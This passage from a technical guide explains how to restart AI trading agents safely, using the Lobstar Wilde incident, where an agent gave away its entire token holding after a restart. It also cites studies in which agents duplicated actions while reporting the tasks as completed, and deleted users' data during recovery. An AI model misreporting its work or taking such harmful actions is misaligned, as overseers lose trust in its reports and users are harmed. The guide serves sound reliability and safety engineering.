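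Before it acts again, the agent therefore needs reconciliation, which means comparing local state with authoritative state and resolving every difference.

### The Lobstar Wilde loss

In February 2026, the AI agent Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens with a market value of several hundred thousand dollars shortly after a restart. Its developer, Nik Pash, described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a crypto wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and the ability to trade. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. When people on Twitter begged the agent for money, it would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and send it to them.

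One morning Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. A tool name in one of its messages had exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The message stayed in the session's transcript, so the provider rejected every further request. The agent's framework, OpenClaw, normally summarises a conversation that gets too long, after prompting the model to save important facts to disk. Neither step could run without a working model, so Pash had to start a new session.

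The files on disk survived, including the agent's personality, notes and list of tools, but the new session did not contain the old conversation, which held the agent's only record of its token balance. Pash told the agent to read its old transcripts. It recovered its habits from them so well that he could not distinguish it from the earlier version. He told it to carry on, but it had not recovered the fact that its wallet already held about 52 million tokens.

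A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and only afterwards checked its balance. It mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought and sent them all.

Press reports give other causes. ForkLog repeated an X user's suggestion that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a number and sent 52.439 million. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, also reported a thousandfold error. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes the transfer to a misread request. Pash's explanation is more plausible than the decimal error because the agent sent its whole balance. A thousandfold error would produce that result only if the agent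 had meant to send exactly one thousandth of what it held. His account is still one developer's reconstruction of his own system's failure.

The valuations differ too. Sikder valued the tokens at roughly $250,000, SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at $441,000 and Pash at $450,000. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, probably because the market had too few buyers for such a large sale. The higher figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price that nobody could have obtained for all of them at once.

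### A restart procedure

The table sets out a restart in seven steps and applies each to Lobstar Wilde.

| Step | What it requires | In the Lobstar Wilde case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stay halted | Send no orders or payments, even though data are arriving | The new session reads its files and sends nothing |
| 2. Stop any older instance | Withdraw its permission to trade | The provider was already rejecting the old session's requests |
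| 3. Fetch the authoritative state | Read balances, open orders and recent fills | The wallet holds about 52 million tokens |
| 4. Compare | Set these figures against the agent's own records | The agent's notes mention no such holding |
| 5. Resolve differences | Find the event that explains each one | The wallet's history shows the gift from the token's creators |
| 6. Resume with small limits | Cap the value of each action | A $500 cap blocks the transfer |
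| 7. Lift the limits | Raise the caps after several actions have the expected result | After a correct gift, about 52 million tokens remain |

The comparison in step 4 would have prevented the loss. The agent fetched the correct balance but had no earlier balance to subtract from it. At SolanaFloor's valuation, $300 bought about 36,000 tokens. If the balance was 52,000,000 before the purchase and 52,036,000 after it, the agent could have worked out how many it had bought. Pash mentions checking a balance before and after a transaction as a protection.

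The $500 cap would have been a second barrier, as long as code outside the model enforced it and valued the tokens at their market price. If the model had supplied the value, it would probably have entered $300.

Checking the wallet's balance again would have helped more than a better memory file. *StateM* (2026) describes software that records an agent's progress, and lists among its limits that it can't reconstruct work nobody saved or restore the model's hidden context. A saved balance also becomes outdated as soon as someone sends the wallet more tokens.

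The new instance should read the position only after any older instance has stopped, because the older one can trade just after the reading and make it wrong. A request such as "sell 10" can also still be on its way to the exchange. Before reading the position, as when it cancels orders, the agent should therefore wait out any age limit the exchange sets on requests, plus the time the exchange's records take to update.

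### Recording an action before taking it

A restarted agent can reconcile more reliably if it has a list of the actions whose results it needs to check. A write-ahead record provides this list. The program saves each intended action to disk before sending the request, then adds the result when it arrives. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes three cases after a crash:

- If there is no record, the program never sent the request.
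- If the record exists and the program can prove that sending had not begun, it can cancel the plan.
- If sending may have begun, the result is unknown until the program gets evidence from the outside system.

In the running example, the agent saves "order 7f3: sell 10, reduce-only" and then sends the order. If its computer crashes before it saves a result, the next instance finds the order with no result recorded and asks the exchange about 7f3. If the agent saved the record only after the exchange replied, a crash could leave no trace of the order, and the next instance would have no reason to ask.

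Even if the agent records its intention first, there is still a gap between the exchange accepting an order and the agent saving the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that no software on the agent's side can remove this gap. It advises designers to rely on evidence of completion from the outside system, such as a fill notice, rather than on the agent's own statement, which may be a guess.

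### Order identifiers that make a repeat harmless

Suppose the exchange replies that it has no order 7f3. If the agent sends the order again, the first request could still arrive. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking before resending can't remove this risk.

Until a delayed request becomes visible, checks cannot distinguish it from one that never arrives. A rule that always completes the task within T seconds when the request never arrives must resend it by then. If a request takes effect δ seconds after the timeout, the records lag by λ seconds, and δ is greater than T + λ, the same rule also resends the delayed request, and the action happens twice. Waiting prevents this only if the agent knows the maximum delay, Δ, and waits Δ + λ seconds before checking.

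Li tested nine models in a simulation of six online services. Leading models instructed to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when it had taken effect and only the reply was missing, but in 56% when the request was still in transit. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agents reported the task as completed.

The agent can avoid duplicates by attaching a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to its first request. The server stores the identifier with the result, and if the same identifier arrives again, it returns the stored result without repeating the action. The agent can then send order 7f3 several times, and it will execute only once. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted an identifier, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the identifier off its first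 attempt or changed it when retrying.

This protection works only if the server registers the identifier before it acts on the request, because two copies may arrive at the same moment. The server must also keep the identifier long enough. An exchange that compares new identifiers only with open orders, for example, would execute a repeat of an order that had already filled. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if it carries the original identifier while the server still honours it, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. A reply of "order does not exist" from a lagging copy of the records is not such proof.

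A language model should not choose the identifier. In the *RetryBench* tests, GPT-5.6 Luna received a valid identifier and an invalid one. It reused the valid one in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a small pilot in which a model issued new identifiers for operations it had already carried out.

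It is safer for ordinary code to create an identifier when the agent decides on an order, save it in the write-ahead record and use it for every attempt. If the identifier were derived from the content of the order, a second intended sale of 10 contracts would look like a repeat of the first.

Identifiers would not have prevented Lobstar Wilde's loss, because the agent sent its tokens only once. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that the agent's recovery did harm in 24.6% of such cases, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. In a third of the harmful recoveries in their sample, the agent deleted a user's data or took a wrong new action, such as ordering the wrong product, rather than duplicating an earlier one. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved one simulated shopping service, so the rate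 may not apply to trading.

Identifiers that make it safe to resend an action don't replace reconciliation either. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested software that crashed just after an action had taken effect but before it could record the result. With identifiers alone, the software never repeated an action, but in all 100 crashes it could not determine whether the action had happened. With reconciliation, it could in all 100. An agent that doesn't know whether a sale went through can't calculate its next order, even if resending the old one is harmless.

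Xu's full set of safeguards cut throughput from 319 to 42 actions per second on the Linux machine. The slowdown would matter to a market maker but hardly to an agent that decides every four minutes. The tests used a local database, so reconciling with a real exchange could take much longer than the median recovery time of 0.28 seconds measured on that machine.

### Leases and fencing tokens

An instance that has stopped responding may be slow rather than crashed, so the restart procedure needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its response. One method is a lease, a permission to act that expires unless its holder renews it. A separate service grants the lease to one instance at a time. If that instance crashes, the lease expires and another instance can take over.

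A lease alone does not stop an instance that freezes from continuing after the lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016), writing about locks shared between computers, explains that the instance can't prevent this by checking the expiry time before each request, because it may freeze between the check and the request. The network can also delay a request that the instance sent in time. He cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

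The solution is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the service grants a lease. Every request carries the leaseholder's token, and the server rejects any request whose token is lower than the highest it has seen. If an exchange does not support this check, the designer can add a gateway, a small program that alone holds the account's keys and passes orders to the exchange.

In the following example, instances A and B can both trade an account that holds 10 contracts, and a lease lasts 30 seconds.

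| Time | Event | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A receives a lease with token 33 | 10 |
| 10 s | A reads the position, decides to sell 10 and freezes before sending the order | 10 |
| 30 s | A's lease expires | 10 |
| 35 s | B receives a lease with token 34 and registers it with the gateway | 10 |
| 40 s | B reads the position and sells 10 | 0 |
| 60 s | A resumes and sends "sell 10" with token 33, which the gateway rejects | 0 |

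Without the gateway's check, A's order would have left the account short 10 contracts. The database etcd, which can serve as a lease service, comes with two small programs that reproduce this kind of error and show how checking the number prevents it.

B has to register its token before reading the position. Otherwise, A could resume just after B reads it, and the gateway would accept A's order because it had not yet received a token above 33.

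The gateway can't recall an order that it has already forwarded. If A had sent its order at 12 seconds and the order was still travelling from the gateway to the exchange when B read the position, token 34 would not stop it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore uses such a number "never as evidence that the previous effect did not happen". To handle this case, A and B need a shared write-ahead record, where B would find A's unfinished order and could resend it with A's identifier instead of creating a new sale.

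Language models make it harder to choose a lease length. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system for sharing documents between agents in which a valid change could be undone because the lease timer expired before the model had finished writing. A model that takes four minutes to decide would outlast a 30-second lease, but a ten-minute lease could keep a backup waiting for ten minutes after a crash. Ordinary code could take the lease only after the model has proposed an order, then check the position again before sending it.

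### When a restart needs a person

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests three questions for deciding how much recovery machinery a program needs: whether a crash would leave important work half-finished, whether the program waits for outside events, and whether it takes actions that it can't reverse. If all three answers are no, a timer, a lock that prevents two copies from running, and a fresh reading of the outside state are usually enough for an automatic restart. The author calls this a working rule, not an experimental result. A program that only collects prices could restart this way, but a trading agent could not, because it can't reverse a filled order.

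A trading agent can restart automatically after a short disconnection if the gateway has shut out older instances, every recorded order has a confirmed result, and the agent's ledger matches the exchange's record. A person should decide whether to restart the agent if any difference between the two records remains unexplained, if half of a hedge is missing, or if the agent has halted repeatedly for the same reason. The Cruise collision showed that a person also needs to decide whether a vehicle restarts after it has hit something.

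The value of human approval depends on the information the approver has. Pash approved Lobstar Wilde's restart because the agent sounded like its former self, but how it sounded was no evidence about its wallet. A better approval screen would list each balance, the agent's own figure for it and any difference between the two, and would keep the agent halted until the person had dealt with every line.

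### How long to wait

An agent that resumes at the first good message can stop and start repeatedly. If a price feed fails for ten seconds every minute, the agent halts 60 times an hour, and each time it may cancel its orders and lose their place in the exchange's queue. If it waits for five minutes of uninterrupted data before resuming, it halts once and stays halted until the feed has recovered. The designer can have the agent double the wait after each relapse, to 10 and then 20 minutes, and call a person after the third. This wait tests whether the feed is stable, unlike the grace periods that give borrowers time to repay after an outage.

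A lease service that crashes and loses its records also needs a waiting period, because it could otherwise grant a lease that another instance still holds. Kleppmann describes advice to keep a crashed lock server off for at least as long as its longest lock lasts, but notes that this relies on an accurate clock.

Waiting also adds to the expected loss, and each extra minute adds more the longer the agent has already been halted. For the $1,000,000 position in the earlier example, extending a halt from 60 to 70 minutes adds about $900 to the expected loss, far more than the entire first half hour adds.

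The agent can avoid much of this cost by partly resuming trading. Once it has the authoritative position, it could send reduce-only orders for anything that is not part of a hedge while it waits for permission to open new positions. Fernandez includes a similar option, in which software narrows what the agent may do when it can establish only part of its authority.

Some evidence may never arrive. In Xu's tests, the full system left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when faults interrupted the saving of evidence, because it would not mark an action as finished without a saved record. An agent that follows this rule needs a deadline, after which it sends a person a list of unresolved actions and open positions.
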